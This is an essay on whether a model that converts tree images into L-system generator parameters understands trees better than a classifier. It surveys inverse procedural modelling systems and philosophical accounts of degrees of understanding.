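# Degrees of understanding: does a model that turns tree images into generator parameters understand more than a classifier?

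## The tree example and the terms it needs

Philosophers generally hold that understanding, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees. A child who has learned that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in its orbit understands a little of why the Earth goes round the Sun, and an astrophysicist understands much more. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) starts from this case and builds a formal logic for statements like "this person understands it better than that one". People who work on AI make similar comparisons between models, but Wei remarks that they often do so without a stable account of what "understanding" means.

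Suppose two such models are given the same black-and-white drawing of a bare tree. One returns the word "tree". The other returns the numbers 25, 0.7 and 10, which a small drawing program can use to redraw the tree, or something close to it. Whether the second model understands trees better, as it seems to, depends partly on the target, meaning the thing that a system understands or fails to understand. The target could be a particular set of images, the shape of trees, or how trees grow, and a system might do well on the images while getting growth entirely wrong.

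### One rule and three numbers

The drawing program is a generator: it takes a short list of numbers and returns an image. It needs only one rule, which belongs to the family of L-systems, rewriting procedures that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced in 1968 to simulate how simple many-celled organisms develop. An L-system starts from a short string of symbols and rewrites all of them at the same moment, again and again. In the tree program the starting string is the single letter A, and the rule is

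```
A → F[+A][−A]
```

so that the first two rewrites give

```
F[+A][−A]
F [+ F[+A][−A] ] [− F[+A][−A] ]
```

A pen then follows the string from left to right. Prusinkiewicz, in *A Look at the Visual Modeling of Plants Using L-Systems*, recounts how he came to read the symbols as commands to a "turtle", the drawing cursor of the programming language LOGO. F draws a segment straight ahead. The plus and minus signs turn the pen left and right by a fixed angle. An opening bracket saves the pen's position and heading, and the matching closing bracket restores them. The brackets make branches possible, because without them the pen could trace only one unbroken line. The letter A marks a bud and draws nothing.

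Each rewrite turns every bud into one segment and two new buds, so ten rewrites produce 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 segments. Given the rule and an upright trunk of known length and position, three numbers determine all the segments: the branching angle (25 degrees), the ratio of a segment's length to that of the one it grows from (0.7), and the depth, or number of rewrites (10). The outermost twigs are 0.7^9, or about 4 per cent, of the trunk's length. Storing the same drawing as a list of segments, with two coordinates for each end, would take 4,092 numbers.

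The textbook chapter *Graphical modeling using L-systems* contains almost the same rule, with an angle of 85 degrees and each segment shorter than its parent by a factor of 1.456. It also contains a variant in which every new segment starts at the same length and each rewrite stretches all the older segments by 1.456. The two rules produce figures with identical proportions, so finished pictures scaled to the same size look the same. But the plants grow differently, because a segment never changes after it is drawn under the original rule, while under the variant it keeps lengthening. The chapter presents the variant as a simple but in principle correct model of how many herbaceous plants develop. A model that recovers the ratio and the angle perfectly from a picture has therefore not determined which way the plant grew. Prusinkiewicz makes a similar distinction between mechanistic plant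 models, which are meant to explain development through the processes that interact in it, and empirical ones, which reproduce a plant's form without simulating what controls it.

### Four systems

Most of what follows concerns models that come out of training. Such a model is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the standard illustration: an image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers, and a network maps the list to a verdict, cat or no cat. During training a procedure presents example images along with the desired outputs and nudges the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Those examples are the training data. Researchers then measure performance on test data, which the network did not meet during training, because a good score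 on the training data could come from storage alone. (Machine-learning writers also call the weights "parameters". That is unfortunate for the tree example, in which the generator parameters are the angle, the ratio and the depth.)

A **lookup table** involves no training in this sense. It stores each picture with an answer and computes nothing from the picture's structure. It is always right on a stored picture but has no entry for one that differs by a single pixel. Because the stored answers can be anything, somebody could enter "25, 0.7, 10" for the drawing of the tree, and the table would return the same output as the model that turns images into generator parameters. Outputting those parameters is therefore not by itself evidence of understanding. Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, makes a similar point about programs that reproduce a set of images, the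 worst of which just prints the stored bits.

A **classifier** maps an image to a label. Ruffini writes this as a function f(x) that returns 1 if the image x shows, say, a hand, and 0 otherwise. All trees with the same label get the same output, so the output doesn't contain the angle of the branches, though the network's intermediate values may.

An **autoencoder** is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training needs no labels because it only reduces the difference between the input image and the decoder's output. The code is "learned" in the sense that no person chose what its numbers stand for. Training finds whatever numbers let the decoder rebuild the images, so the fourth number might track some blend of trunk thickness, lean and bushiness that has no name.

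The **parameter estimator** maps an image x to generator parameters θ. The generator g, which Ruffini calls a generating function, maps them back to an image, x = g(θ). The estimator succeeds when the redrawn picture is close to the original. One convenient way to train it is to pick angles, ratios and depths at random, run the generator, and have the network recover the numbers from the resulting pictures. Since a program picked the numbers, nobody has to label the pictures. *PlantPose* (2026), which trains a network to find the skeletons of plants in images, generates synthetic training trees in much this way, using a hand-written L-system with joint angles drawn at random between 10 and 35 degrees.

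The autoencoder and the estimator with its generator both turn a picture into a short list of numbers, then turn those numbers into a picture. They differ in where the part that does the second step came from.

### Who wrote the generator

In the example so far, a programmer wrote the facts about trees into the rule before training began: trees fork, every bough repeats the pattern of the whole, and twigs are shorter than the branches that bear them. The network learned to read three quantities off a picture. The program can still draw trees without the network if someone types in the numbers by hand. If the generator is removed instead, the network still returns 25, 0.7 and 10, but those numbers describe nothing by themselves. The network would have ended up with the same weights if the programmer had thought of the drawings as river deltas or the airways of a lung, which also branch.

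So a good part of the understanding in this version is the programmer's. Lee, Li and Benes (2023) observe in *Latent L-systems* that hand-built procedural generators have unintuitive parameters and often require expert knowledge to use. This gives some idea of how much people contribute before a network is involved.

A defender of the estimator can reply that we should credit the network and generator together. A botany student who learned the branching rule from a textbook did not invent it either, and that does not count against her understanding. I think the reply is fair, but it changes the comparison. The original claim compared a model that returns numbers with one that returns a word, and this reply adds a drawing program to the first model only. The student can also do things with the rule that nobody has yet shown the network and generator can do, such as noticing a tree that the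 rule does not fit.

In the other version, training produces the generator too. The decoder of an autoencoder is a learned generator, and Lee and colleagues built a tree generator from a transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. If a learned generator contains a branching rule, the system got that rule from data, and the worry about the programmer mostly no longer applies. But someone has to check that the generator contains such a rule. A decoder could redraw its training pictures by combining stored pieces of twig and trunk, and on familiar pictures its output would look much the same as that of a decoder with a branching rule.

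Real systems also fall between these versions. In *Coding the Visual World*, Eppel (2026) gave photographs to vision-language models, which take both images and text, and asked them to write code simulating the process that formed the pattern in each picture. For trees and other vegetation, GPT and Gemini models wrote L-systems and chose branching rules to suit the image. The results were rough but had the right overall branching. No programmer gave the models a tree generator, but L-systems were a well-known formalism developed decades earlier. Choosing and tuning that formalism is harder than filling in three blanks but easier than inventing it.

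### What "more" could mean

"Understands more" has at least three readings, and the tree models do not line up in the same order on all of them.

Understanding more can mean having more facts about the target. Suppose the estimator gives the angle in whole degrees up to 90, the ratio in hundredths up to 1, and a depth from 1 to 12. That makes 108,000 possible answers, or about 17 bits of information per picture, against a single bit for a classifier that answers "tree" or "not a tree". A classifier with a thousand species labels provides only about 10 bits, but it separates oak from ash, which the angle, ratio and depth may not. A big enough lookup table would provide more information than any of these models. Few philosophers would accept this as the relevant sense of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly separates understanding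 from the accumulation of facts. The highest of its three tiers is a grasp of the principles that unify many facts, above having concepts and representing the state of the world.

That points to depth. One may understand a thing more by having a deeper account of it, meaning an account from which a lot follows. It follows from the toy rule that each bough is a small copy of the tree and that the number of twigs doubles with every round of branching, so nobody has to record these as separate facts. The estimator looks most impressive on this reading, but the question of who wrote the generator also matters most here, because the deep part is the generator's rule.

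On the remaining reading, a system understands more if it handles new cases more reliably. Freeborn's account tends toward this reading. It holds that a child who can sort unfamiliar pets into dogs and cats already understands something about dogs and cats, even if the child can't explain how they do it. By the same standard, a classifier that correctly labels new pictures of trees understands something about trees, and it may even understand more than the estimator. For example, a fir has one straight trunk with side branches all the way up, and no choice of angle, ratio and depth makes the toy rule draw that shape. Given a picture of a fir, the estimator will still return three numbers and the program will draw a forking shape from them, while a decent classifier will label the picture "tree".

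A high test score is also not enough to establish that a model is reliable. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who learns that a diagnostic model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark. They argue that the model could achieve this score while relying heavily on superficial cues, and that only something inside the model that persists from case to case could justify trusting it on an untested case.

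### The argument in premises

The intuition about the tree models can now take the form of a short argument, with P standing for some property still to name.

1. Other things equal, a system that has more of P with respect to a target understands that target more.
2. The parameter estimator has more of P than the classifier, with respect to trees.
3. So, other things equal, the parameter estimator understands trees more.

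The argument's form is valid whatever P is, but it is hard to find a P that makes both premises true. If P is the amount of detail in the output, premise 2 is plainly true and premise 1 is false, as the lookup table shows. If P is a grasp of how trees grow, premise 1 is hard to deny, but the two L-systems that produce the same finished picture give reason to doubt premise 2. The argument seems stronger than it is when the meaning of P shifts unnoticed between the premises.

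Eppel proposes that P is generation. Eppel writes that simple algorithms can classify images, but that simulating the system in an image requires genuine understanding of the processes that formed it. This proposal is hard to apply to the experiments, because in about half of the cases the models did not follow the instruction to simulate the physics and instead wrote code that copied the look of the photograph. These copies often resembled the photograph more closely than actual simulations did, so P can't be the likeness of the redrawn picture.

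Other candidate marks of understanding are compression, invariance under changes that should not matter, building from reusable parts, and the ability to answer what would have happened had something been different. Queloz and Beckmann review a similar list from the philosophical literature and find that accounts differ on which mark is central. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of how the field uses its main terms, similarly argues that disputes over whether AI systems understand often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from conflicting evidence. It adds that clarifying the concepts will not settle the matter alone. This is certainly true for the tree models, because premise 2 is a claim about what particular networks do with particular pictures, and checking it requires examining those networks.

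## Systems that recover generator parameters from images of trees

Computer graphics researchers call the parameter estimator's task inverse procedural modelling, which means finding rules and numbers that would produce a given shape, or the shape in a given picture. The generator applies the same angle and ratio at every fork, so a small error in either can change the whole figure. Many generators also make random choices as they run. An L-system, for instance, may have two rules for one letter and pick between them with fixed probabilities. The same parameters then produce a different tree on every run, and a picture shows only one of them.

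### Inferring the rule as well as the numbers

Up to 2020, people wrote the rule in most systems for this task and the system adjusted the rule's numbers, like the estimator in the tree example. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2020) set out to recover the rule too in *Inverse Procedural Modeling of Branching Structures by Inferring L-Systems*. Their system takes a flat picture of a branching figure and returns a complete L-system.

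The system first uses a neural network to search the picture for eight small patterns that the researchers specified beforehand, including a single line, a line with one side branch, and several kinds of fork. The network draws a tilted box around each one to record its position, direction and size. A program made the training pictures by combining the eight patterns with random rotations, sizes and overlaps. Its rules differed from those used for the test pictures.

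The next step joins the parts into a tree. Neighbouring boxes often overlap, so linking every touching pair would create loops. Instead, the program scores each pair by the gap between the boxes along the directions they point in, and keeps the loop-free set of links with the smallest total score. It then writes the tree out from the trunk as a long string that describes only that picture. To shorten the string, the program finds the largest sub-branch that occurs more than once, replaces every copy with a new letter, and adds a rule that expands the letter. It repeats this as long as a total over all the rules keeps falling, where each rule contributes a weighted sum of its length and the number of times it is used to produce the picture. This stage ignores branch angles and lengths.

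Afterwards, the program collects all the copies of a symbol that sit at the same place in the same rule and averages their measured angles and sizes, which removes some of the detector's noise.

The grammar can now redraw the picture but can't draw anything else. For a regular figure with three levels of forks it might read, with the lengths left out:

```
S → F[+A][−A]
A → F[+B][−B]
B → F[+F][−F]
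```

In the last step, the program merges similar rules. Each merge shortens the grammar but also changes it, so the program weighs the number of symbols saved against the number of edits needed to turn one rule into the other. Here the three rules merge into S → F[+S][−S], the toy rule from the tree example with a different letter. The picture had three levels of branching, but the merged rule can produce ten. A second rule, the stretching variant of growth, multiplies the length of every existing segment by a constant at each rewrite. A finished picture cannot show whether the tree grew this way, so the rule appears in the output because of the format the researchers chose.

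On 150 synthetic images, the recovered angles were off by an average of 2.56 degrees and the scaling factors by 14 per cent. Two cases show that accurate parameters and an accurate redrawing do not always go together. In the first, the system compressed a string of 297 symbols to a grammar of 18, the same length as the true grammar, and estimated an angle of 43.1 degrees instead of 40. The largest gap between the redrawn figure and the original was 13.7 per cent of the picture's diagonal, presumably because the small error recurs at every level. In the second, the true rule applied an angle of 8 degrees several times in a row. The system returned a different rule with a single turn of 20 degrees, yet the largest gap was only 5.8 per cent.

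Without training on such images, the system also captured the branching of a river's streams and of a Lichtenberg figure, the trace an electrical discharge leaves in a material. With real photographs, Guo and colleagues first reduced the image to edges or a skeleton, because training the detector on photographs would have required thousands of annotated examples.

People supplied the generator's drawing commands, its eight patterns and the format of its rules. The system infers the branching rule by a separate search for each picture, and it uses its trained network only to detect parts.

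### Learning the generator from simulated trees

Two systems from 2023 put the generator inside a trained network. Neither takes a picture as input in its basic form, so they correspond to the drawing program in the tree example rather than the estimator.

*DeepTree* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to grow a three-dimensional tree one node at a time. The input includes a single node's position, thickness, distance from the root and place in the branching order, as well as the tree's species and age. One network gives the probability that each of up to three child nodes exists. Other networks, which also receive the predictions for any earlier children, then predict each child's direction, length and thickness. The procedure repeats on the new nodes until no branch has children to add. When the researchers gave the first network only a node's position, growth never stopped.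 It began to stop once they added thickness, which helps to tell a twig from a trunk.

An existing procedural model with 29 parameters generated the training data of 500 trees for each of eight species. The network that predicts children was right in 83 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the species. To test the whole system, Zhou and colleagues used it to generate another 500 trees per species and compared them with the procedural ones. Between the two populations, branch lengths differed by 11 per cent, the number of branches by 18 per cent, and branching angles by 4 to 6 per cent. The researchers state that *DeepTree* is not a reconstruction method, although a version that also receives laser-scan points can follow the outline of a scanned tree.

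*DeepTree* can regrow one of its own trees exactly if it starts from the same root node and the same random seed. Zhou and colleagues use this to compare storage sizes, of which these are four of the eight species:

| Species | Root node plus network | Skeleton of the branches | Surface mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beech | 913 kB | 1.85 MB | 24.08 MB |
| Pine | 913 kB | 1.81 MB | 23.86 MB |
| Oak | 913 kB | 0.78 MB | 10.18 MB |
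| Walnut | 913 kB | 0.74 MB | 10.97 MB |

The mesh of a beech takes up 26 times as much space as the network that can regrow it, but this overstates the compression, because a simple routine can rebuild the mesh's thousands of surface points from the skeleton. For oak and walnut, the skeleton is smaller than the network. The network saves the most space when many trees share it, since each tree adds only a 52-byte root node. A thousand beeches would need less than 1 MB in this form, compared with about 1.85 GB as skeletons. This only works for trees that *DeepTree* itself has grown. A real beech in a garden has no known seed, and there may be no seed that produces it. This matters for any bit count that treats compression as a sign of understanding.

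The transformer in *Latent L-systems* writes trees as L-system strings. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network for each of six species, using 155,000 simulated trees in total. In the simulator, buds bent towards the light, competed for space and went dormant after too long in the shade. Each tree became a string of drawing commands, with side branches in brackets. A bracketed branch can push two neighbouring parts of the trunk far apart in the string, and networks trained on the raw strings did not learn to close the brackets they had opened. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced every branch with a placeholder letter and grouped the removed branches by level. The trained network writes a trunk with placeholders, then a branch for each placeholder, and so on until none remain. This is string rewriting as in any L-system, except that the network writes a new replacement each time instead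 of applying a fixed rule.

Lee and colleagues compared 200 generated trees per species with the simulated ones. Angles differed by 6.1 per cent on average and branch lengths by 2.5 per cent. Overall width and height matched less well, differing by 19.7 and 21.9 per cent. The generated trees also varied more than the training trees in several measurements. From this they conclude that the networks had not memorised their data. The greater variation is evidence against copying whole trees, but recombining stored branches could produce a similar spread.

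In both systems, the networks learned the generator from the output of another that people had written. The researchers knew of no large collection of real trees in three dimensions to use instead. Bedrich Benes, who worked on both systems, says in Purdue University's *AI learns to simulate how trees grow and shape* that the models simulate "tree developmental algorithms", not nature. If the simulator misrepresents how shade affects a bud, a network that copies the mistake will score better than one that doesn't. The test results are therefore good evidence about the shapes a particular simulator produces, but much weaker evidence about how trees grow.

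### From a single image to a tree

Benes named the step from a phone photograph to three-dimensional geometry as the next goal. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ProcGen3D*, describe a system that attempts it. The system takes one colour image and returns the branches of the tree as a graph, meaning a list of points in space and the connections between them. A transformer writes the graph one branch segment at a time. A search then improves on its first guesses: the system tries several candidates for the next segment, lets the transformer continue each one for a few more, draws the resulting outlines, and prefers the candidate whose outline overlaps best with the outline of the tree in the photograph. (A search of this kind can use other measures of fit, including a classifier's score.)

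The training images came from Infinigen, a hand-written generator of natural scenes, which produced 10,000 examples per category. Zhang and colleagues kept 400 of these for testing and measured the average gap between the reconstructed and true surfaces of each tree. For bare trees, *ProcGen3D*'s gap was 0.0265, against 0.0459 for TRELLIS and 0.0479 for Wonder3D, two general-purpose systems that turn images into 3D objects. For trees in leaf, it was 0.0648, against 0.0745 for the best competing system. *ProcGen3D* had trained on thousands of trees from the same generator as the test trees, an advantage the other systems presumably lacked. Real photographs have no true 3D shape to compare against, so the researchers could only judge those results by eye.

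Leaves also caused errors in the search. A leafy crown has a wide, solid outline, and the system tended to fill it with branches that weren't there, which made the branching structure slightly less accurate than without the search.

*ProcGen3D* outputs a graph, which is a different kind of output from the three numbers in the tree example. Zhang and colleagues chose to predict a graph because the generator's random choices make its original parameters very hard to recover. A standard tree in their data has 50 to 400 points, or up to 1,200 coordinates. The graph records where each branch is, but it contains no rule that the boughs resemble one another. The supplied generator then adds bark, thickness and leaves.

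Yun, Uyehara and colleagues (2026) come closer to the original idea in *A Vision Language Model for Generating Procedural Plant Architecture Representations*. They trained a vision-language model to turn an image of a cowpea, a bean plant, into a file from which a plant simulator can rebuild it organ by organ, with the lengths and angles of its stems and leaves. The simulator grew 10,000 plants for 40 days each, which gave 400,000 pairs of image and file. When the model was given the correct preceding part of the file at every step, its predictions reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no wrong or missing items. It also estimated the number and total area of leaves better than methods that predict these directly from image features, even though many leaves are hidden behind others.

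Part of this success may not depend on the image, because the simulator sets some angles to the same value in every plant, and a network can learn to output that value without using the picture. Yun and colleagues used only simulated images and left real ones to future work. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) uses real drone images, but its task is coarser. The models see a few worked examples and then write the settings for simulating a whole plot of crops.

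People supplied the generator in all of these systems except Eppel's, in which general-purpose models write the generating code themselves. To score the results, a human or another model tried to pick, from ten generated images, the one that matched a given photograph. The judges chose correctly in 35 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the judge, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. These figures cover all kinds of images, not only trees. The test is also weak evidence that the parameters are right, because a judge can match an oak to its photograph even when every angle in the code is wrong.

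### Why a picture may not fix the parameters

Suppose the camera is far enough away that perspective hardly matters. The picture then keeps a branch's height and its sideways extent and loses its depth, which is what geometers call a parallel projection. Take a branch of length 1 that leans 45 degrees away from a vertical trunk. If it lies in the picture plane, it appears with its true length and lean. Now turn it 60 degrees about the trunk, out of the picture plane. Its height stays at cos 45° = 0.707, but the camera sees only 0.707 × cos 60° = 0.354 of its sideways extent. The branch in the picture therefore has a length of √(0.707² + 0.354²) = 0.79, and since 0.354/0.707 is one half, it leans 26.6 degrees. In general, for a branch of length ℓ with lean α and turn φ:

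```
length in the picture      = ℓ · √(cos²α + sin²α · cos²φ)
tan (lean in the picture)  = tan α · cos φ
```

A branch of length 0.79 that leans 26.6 degrees within the picture plane looks the same in a photograph as one of length 1.2 that leans 54 degrees and is turned about 69 degrees out of that plane. Describing a branch takes three numbers (length, lean and turn), but the picture supplies only two, so a whole range of branches fits it. An estimator that always chose the branch lying in the picture plane would reproduce the photograph perfectly, but its tree would look flat from the side.

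The 2020 system for inferring L-systems avoids the ambiguity by treating every figure as flat, so it takes each angle in the picture as the true angle. Another option is to assume the branch's real length. If it is 1, the missing depth must be √(1 − 0.625) = 0.61, but the branch could still point towards the camera or away from it. Knowing the real lean leaves the same two possibilities. Colour and shading can distinguish them, because they show which branch passes in front of another. This may partly explain why the error of Zhang and colleagues' system rose from 0.0265 to 0.0485 when they gave it only the outline of a bare tree.

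A shared rule can also help. If all the side branches lean at the same angle and grow in many directions around the trunk, some will lie close to the picture plane, and none can appear to lean further than it really does. The widest lean in the picture is then a good estimate of the true one. This is an advantage of having a generator, but it depends on the assumption being true of the tree, which a picture of one side can't fully confirm.

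A second photograph, taken from the side at a known angle, shows the turned branch's missing depth of 0.61, and the two pictures together fix its position in space. Someone still has to match the twigs in one picture to those in the other, and branches behind leaves may appear in neither. According to *TreeON* (2026), recent systems that reconstruct trees from images often rely on several views, on knowing the tree's genus, or on detailed labels of what the image shows. *Modeling Branches for Active Manipulation using Iterative Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes single-image methods as inferring a plausible structure, and dense laser scanning as recovering structure in detail.

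Trained networks also add an assumption from their training data. If most of the training trees that fit a given picture have branches leaning about 45 degrees, the network will tend to answer 45. This is usually a good answer for test trees from the same generator, but it may be wrong for a photograph of an unusual tree, and the error may not be visible in the redrawn picture.

Even a perfect 3D scan would not determine every parameter. Lee and colleagues point out that a Y-shaped fork could be a branch that splits into two, or a main branch with a side branch on its left or right, and that each reading gives a different L-system string. They choose between these readings by convention, based on the fork's angle and the sizes of its two arms. The same scan would also fit both of the growth rules that end in identical shapes. Telling those rules apart would require measuring the same segments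 at different ages. The cowpea simulations contain such a series, with an image for each of 40 days, but each training example pairs a plant's appearance on one day with its structure on that day.

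## What philosophers mean by understanding more or less

Philosophers call the understanding of a whole subject matter, such as trees, objectual understanding. Understanding why concerns a single fact and what explains it, such as why an ash tree dropped its leaves in July. Jonathan Kvanvig identifies objectual understanding by the noun phrase that follows the verb, "as in understanding the presidency, or the president, or politics" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*).

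Whether a classifier can understand trees depends partly on how understanding a subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, relates to understanding why. Kvanvig argued that objectual understanding does not reduce to explanation. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, replies that Kvanvig fails to establish this and proposes a way to carry out the reduction. If Khalifa is right, a system that can't explain anything about trees has a weak claim to understand them. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, allows that someone can understand a subject through a theory that explains nothing and only sorts things into classes. A botanist's identification key would be such a theory, and a network that names species does a similar job without an explicit key.

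Philosophers also disagree about how understanding differs from knowledge. Someone can know that an eclipse occurred without understanding why. On the traditional view, which Grimm describes in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, she lacks only knowledge of the causes. The usual difficulty for this view is a student who memorises the correct explanation, such as the one in Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* (2015) who has learned by heart why gravitational acceleration doesn't depend on mass. Many philosophers say that she knows the explanation but doesn't understand the fact. Khalifa answers that she understands it a little. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), Grimm counts understanding as a kind of knowledge but argues that the "grasping" typical of understanding is a different psychological act from the one that often goes with knowing. Most accounts of degrees of understanding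 try to say what the student lacks.

### Connections, explanations and use

Perhaps her facts are not connected. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, describes what the Greeks sought as the ability to "grasp" or "see" how the parts of the world fit together, and Kvanvig also treats connections as central. Kelp tests this idea with a man who knows four things about a strip of blue litmus paper: a drop of a substance turned it red, acids and only acids do this, the substance is an acid, and the paper turned red because the substance is an acid. But he heard each fact from a different person in a different language, and he hasn't put them together. He has the knowledge but hardly any understanding, because he doesn't believe any of these facts on the basis of the others.

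Kelp measures how well someone understands a phenomenon by how close they come to understanding it maximally. Someone with maximal understanding knows everything about the phenomenon, and their beliefs rest on one another in the way that the facts explain and support one another. "Everything" includes the phenomenon's place among other phenomena, so for trees it would run from the shape of a leaf to the history of forests. Kelp tentatively suggests that completeness corresponds to breadth of understanding and connectedness to depth, but does not precisely define the distance from maximal understanding.

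Both tree models are very far from that ideal. A network that only answers "tree" gives one fact per picture and the estimator gives three, so the estimator's understanding is slightly broader, at least until the classifier is trained to name species. The three numbers are as unconnected as the four sentences about litmus paper. The connections are in the generator, where the ratio and the depth together determine the size of the twigs. The estimator's understanding is therefore deeper only if the generator is counted as part of the estimator.

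In later work that Baumberger discusses, Grimm distinguishes two grades of understanding. Minimal understanding, which young children and higher animals can have, is a reliable grasp of how one thing depends on another. Reflective understanding adds the ability to articulate that dependency. Baumberger objects that articulating a dependency isn't the same as grasping it more reliably, so the higher grade seems to be understanding combined with something else. A classifier that works on new pictures is a candidate for the lower grade, although the dependency it uses may be between pixels and labels and have little to do with trees. The estimator doesn't reach the higher grade by printing "25", because that number is only a measurement, and the statement that every bough repeats the whole is in the programmer's rule.

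In another paper from 2013, which Kelp examines in detail, Khalifa starts from explanation instead. He takes a correct and good explanation as the ideal and measures other states by how nearly they provide the benefits of knowing one. How the tree models compare then depends heavily on what is to be explained. The generator can explain features of the drawing, such as the number of its outermost twigs, which follows from the depth. A label can't explain such features, but neither model can explain why a living oak forks where it does.

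Kelp objects that understanding can improve while the explanation stays the same. A student learns the correct explanation of something, then hears an equally plausible rival, and later learns of an argument that the rival is impossible. She understands better at the end than at the start, though she accepts the same explanation. Similarly, a system that could consider both of the growth rules that draw identical finished trees, and exclude one, would understand more than a system that merely happened to contain the right one. The estimator can't do this because it has no way to represent the choice between the two rules.

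Other philosophers focus on what a person can do. Alison Hills connects understanding with the ability to draw conclusions and give explanations, including in new and hypothetical cases. Henk de Regt, who developed his view partly with Dennis Dieks, asks whether scientists can use a theory. He considers a theory intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) applies de Regt's idea to machine learning and suggests that good data visualisation can make a model more intelligible.

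A person can recognise consequences of the toy tree rule in this way. Each segment is 0.7 times as long as its parent, so the path from the ground to a twig gets longer with every rewrite but never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 trunk lengths. Someone who sees why can also tell, without drawing anything, that the path would grow without limit if the ratio were 1 or more. The estimator and generator can't do this. They can draw the tree at depths 10 and 12, and a person may notice that its size has hardly changed. By de Regt's standard, the person understands something about the rule that the estimator and generator do not. Hills's hypothetical cases are slightly easier for the pair, because the generator can draw the tree with a wider angle if someone types one in, while the classifier has no angle to change.

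Kelp thinks ability is the wrong measure. He imagines a being who knows everything, including how things are connected, but cannot infer or predict anything. Such a being would surely understand everything. This is a reasonable argument about what understanding is, but it doesn't help much with detecting it. Much of the evidence about trained networks comes from what they can do, so someone who agrees with Kelp will still need tests like those Hills and de Regt suggest.

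Baumberger's account includes most of these ideas. An agent understands a subject by means of a theory to the degree that she grasps the theory, that it fits the facts, and that she has good reason to accept it. Here, grasping a theory means being able to use it. The agent must also accept the theory sufficiently, but accepting it more firmly than that doesn't increase her understanding. For example, a scientist doesn't understand the climate better just because she is more committed to her model.

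On this account, how well the estimator fits the facts depends on the picture, since the toy rule suits a forking drawing but fits a fir very poorly. Both models make good use of what they have learned within their single task. But Baumberger's climate scientist relies on a model because an evaluation supports it. The estimator has no attitude toward its generator and would keep using a bad one, so any good reasons for relying on the generator belong to the people who tested the system.

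### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn deliberately leaves human psychology out, so that the account can apply to machines. An agent understands a property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The agent contains a part that functions as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to those of the target.
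4. The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

One of the worked examples is a physics student with pen and paper who wants to predict how many unstable barium nuclei will remain in a sample. Her model is the equation

```
dN/dt = −λN
```

which states that nuclei decay at a rate proportional to the number left. She reads N as the expected number of nuclei and t as the time on the laboratory clock, and takes λ from a measurement of the half-life. These are the links. Solving the equation is the derivation, and because it gives an answer for any time and any starting number, she hasn't just memorised a list of counts. Someone with the same equation and no idea what its letters stood for would have the model without the links.

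"Adequate" means adequate for the agent's purpose, so the model may simplify or even distort. To test the second condition, take a situation ω, change it in some way π that leaves the property alone, and compare the system's predictions:

```
p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))
```

Here p̂ is system S's prediction about the property. For a picture of a tree, π might be a change of lighting. Freeborn rightly treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient, since a system that answers "tree" to everything would always pass. A supplementary test is whether the system's model has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples, as a lookup table does. A system's degree of understanding then increases with how far it compresses the stable structure of the target and with the range of changes under which its predictions still hold.

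The remaining conditions largely determine which links belong to the agent. A link must be in place before the system goes into use, run automatically, and form part of the system's own ability to get from situations to outputs. If a researcher trains a separate tool to read branch angles from a classifier's intermediate values, that is evidence that the classifier contains the information, but the classifier still can't derive the angle. Similarly, the estimator and generator can form one agent if software passes the numbers directly between them, but they probably don't if a person types the numbers in. It seems odd that understanding trees should depend on how the numbers are transferred.

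Freeborn has trouble with the same boundary. In one experiment, a network learns the values of a function at points in space. The function is zero on the surface of a ring, and the question is whether the system understands that the surface has exactly one hole. A standard procedure extracts the surface from the network, and a further calculation counts the holes. Freeborn includes both steps in the agent in the main text, but in a footnote describes the extraction as a tool of the human investigator, not part of the agent. Either reading is natural, and much the same is true of the hand-written tree generator.

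If both systems pass the tests, the classifier understands which pictures show trees, and the estimator understands the angle, ratio and depth of drawings like those it trained on. These are different properties, so meeting the four conditions does not by itself show that either system understands more than the other.

### From Brahe to Gauss

Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with a series of astronomers and mathematicians who shared a target, the motion of the planets. Tycho Brahe recorded positions with great accuracy and could predict where Mars would soon be by interpolation. Johannes Kepler recognised that the orbits are ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and derived positions from that. Isaac Newton showed that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss supplied a deeper model, a field that spreads evenly from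 a point in three-dimensional space, from which the inverse square follows. Freeborn holds that each understood more than the one before. (The real Brahe also had a planetary theory, in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun, so in this sequence he really stands for his tables.)

Newton could predict planets' orbits more accurately than Kepler, because he accounted for the planets' pull on one another, which makes their orbits depart slightly from perfect ellipses. Gauss's law gives the same force as Newton's, so it changes no predictions, but it adds a reason for the exponent. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so if a fixed amount of field spreads over larger and larger spheres, its strength must fall as 1/r². In a space with only two dimensions, the field would spread over circles, whose length grows in proportion to r, and the force would fall as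 1/r.

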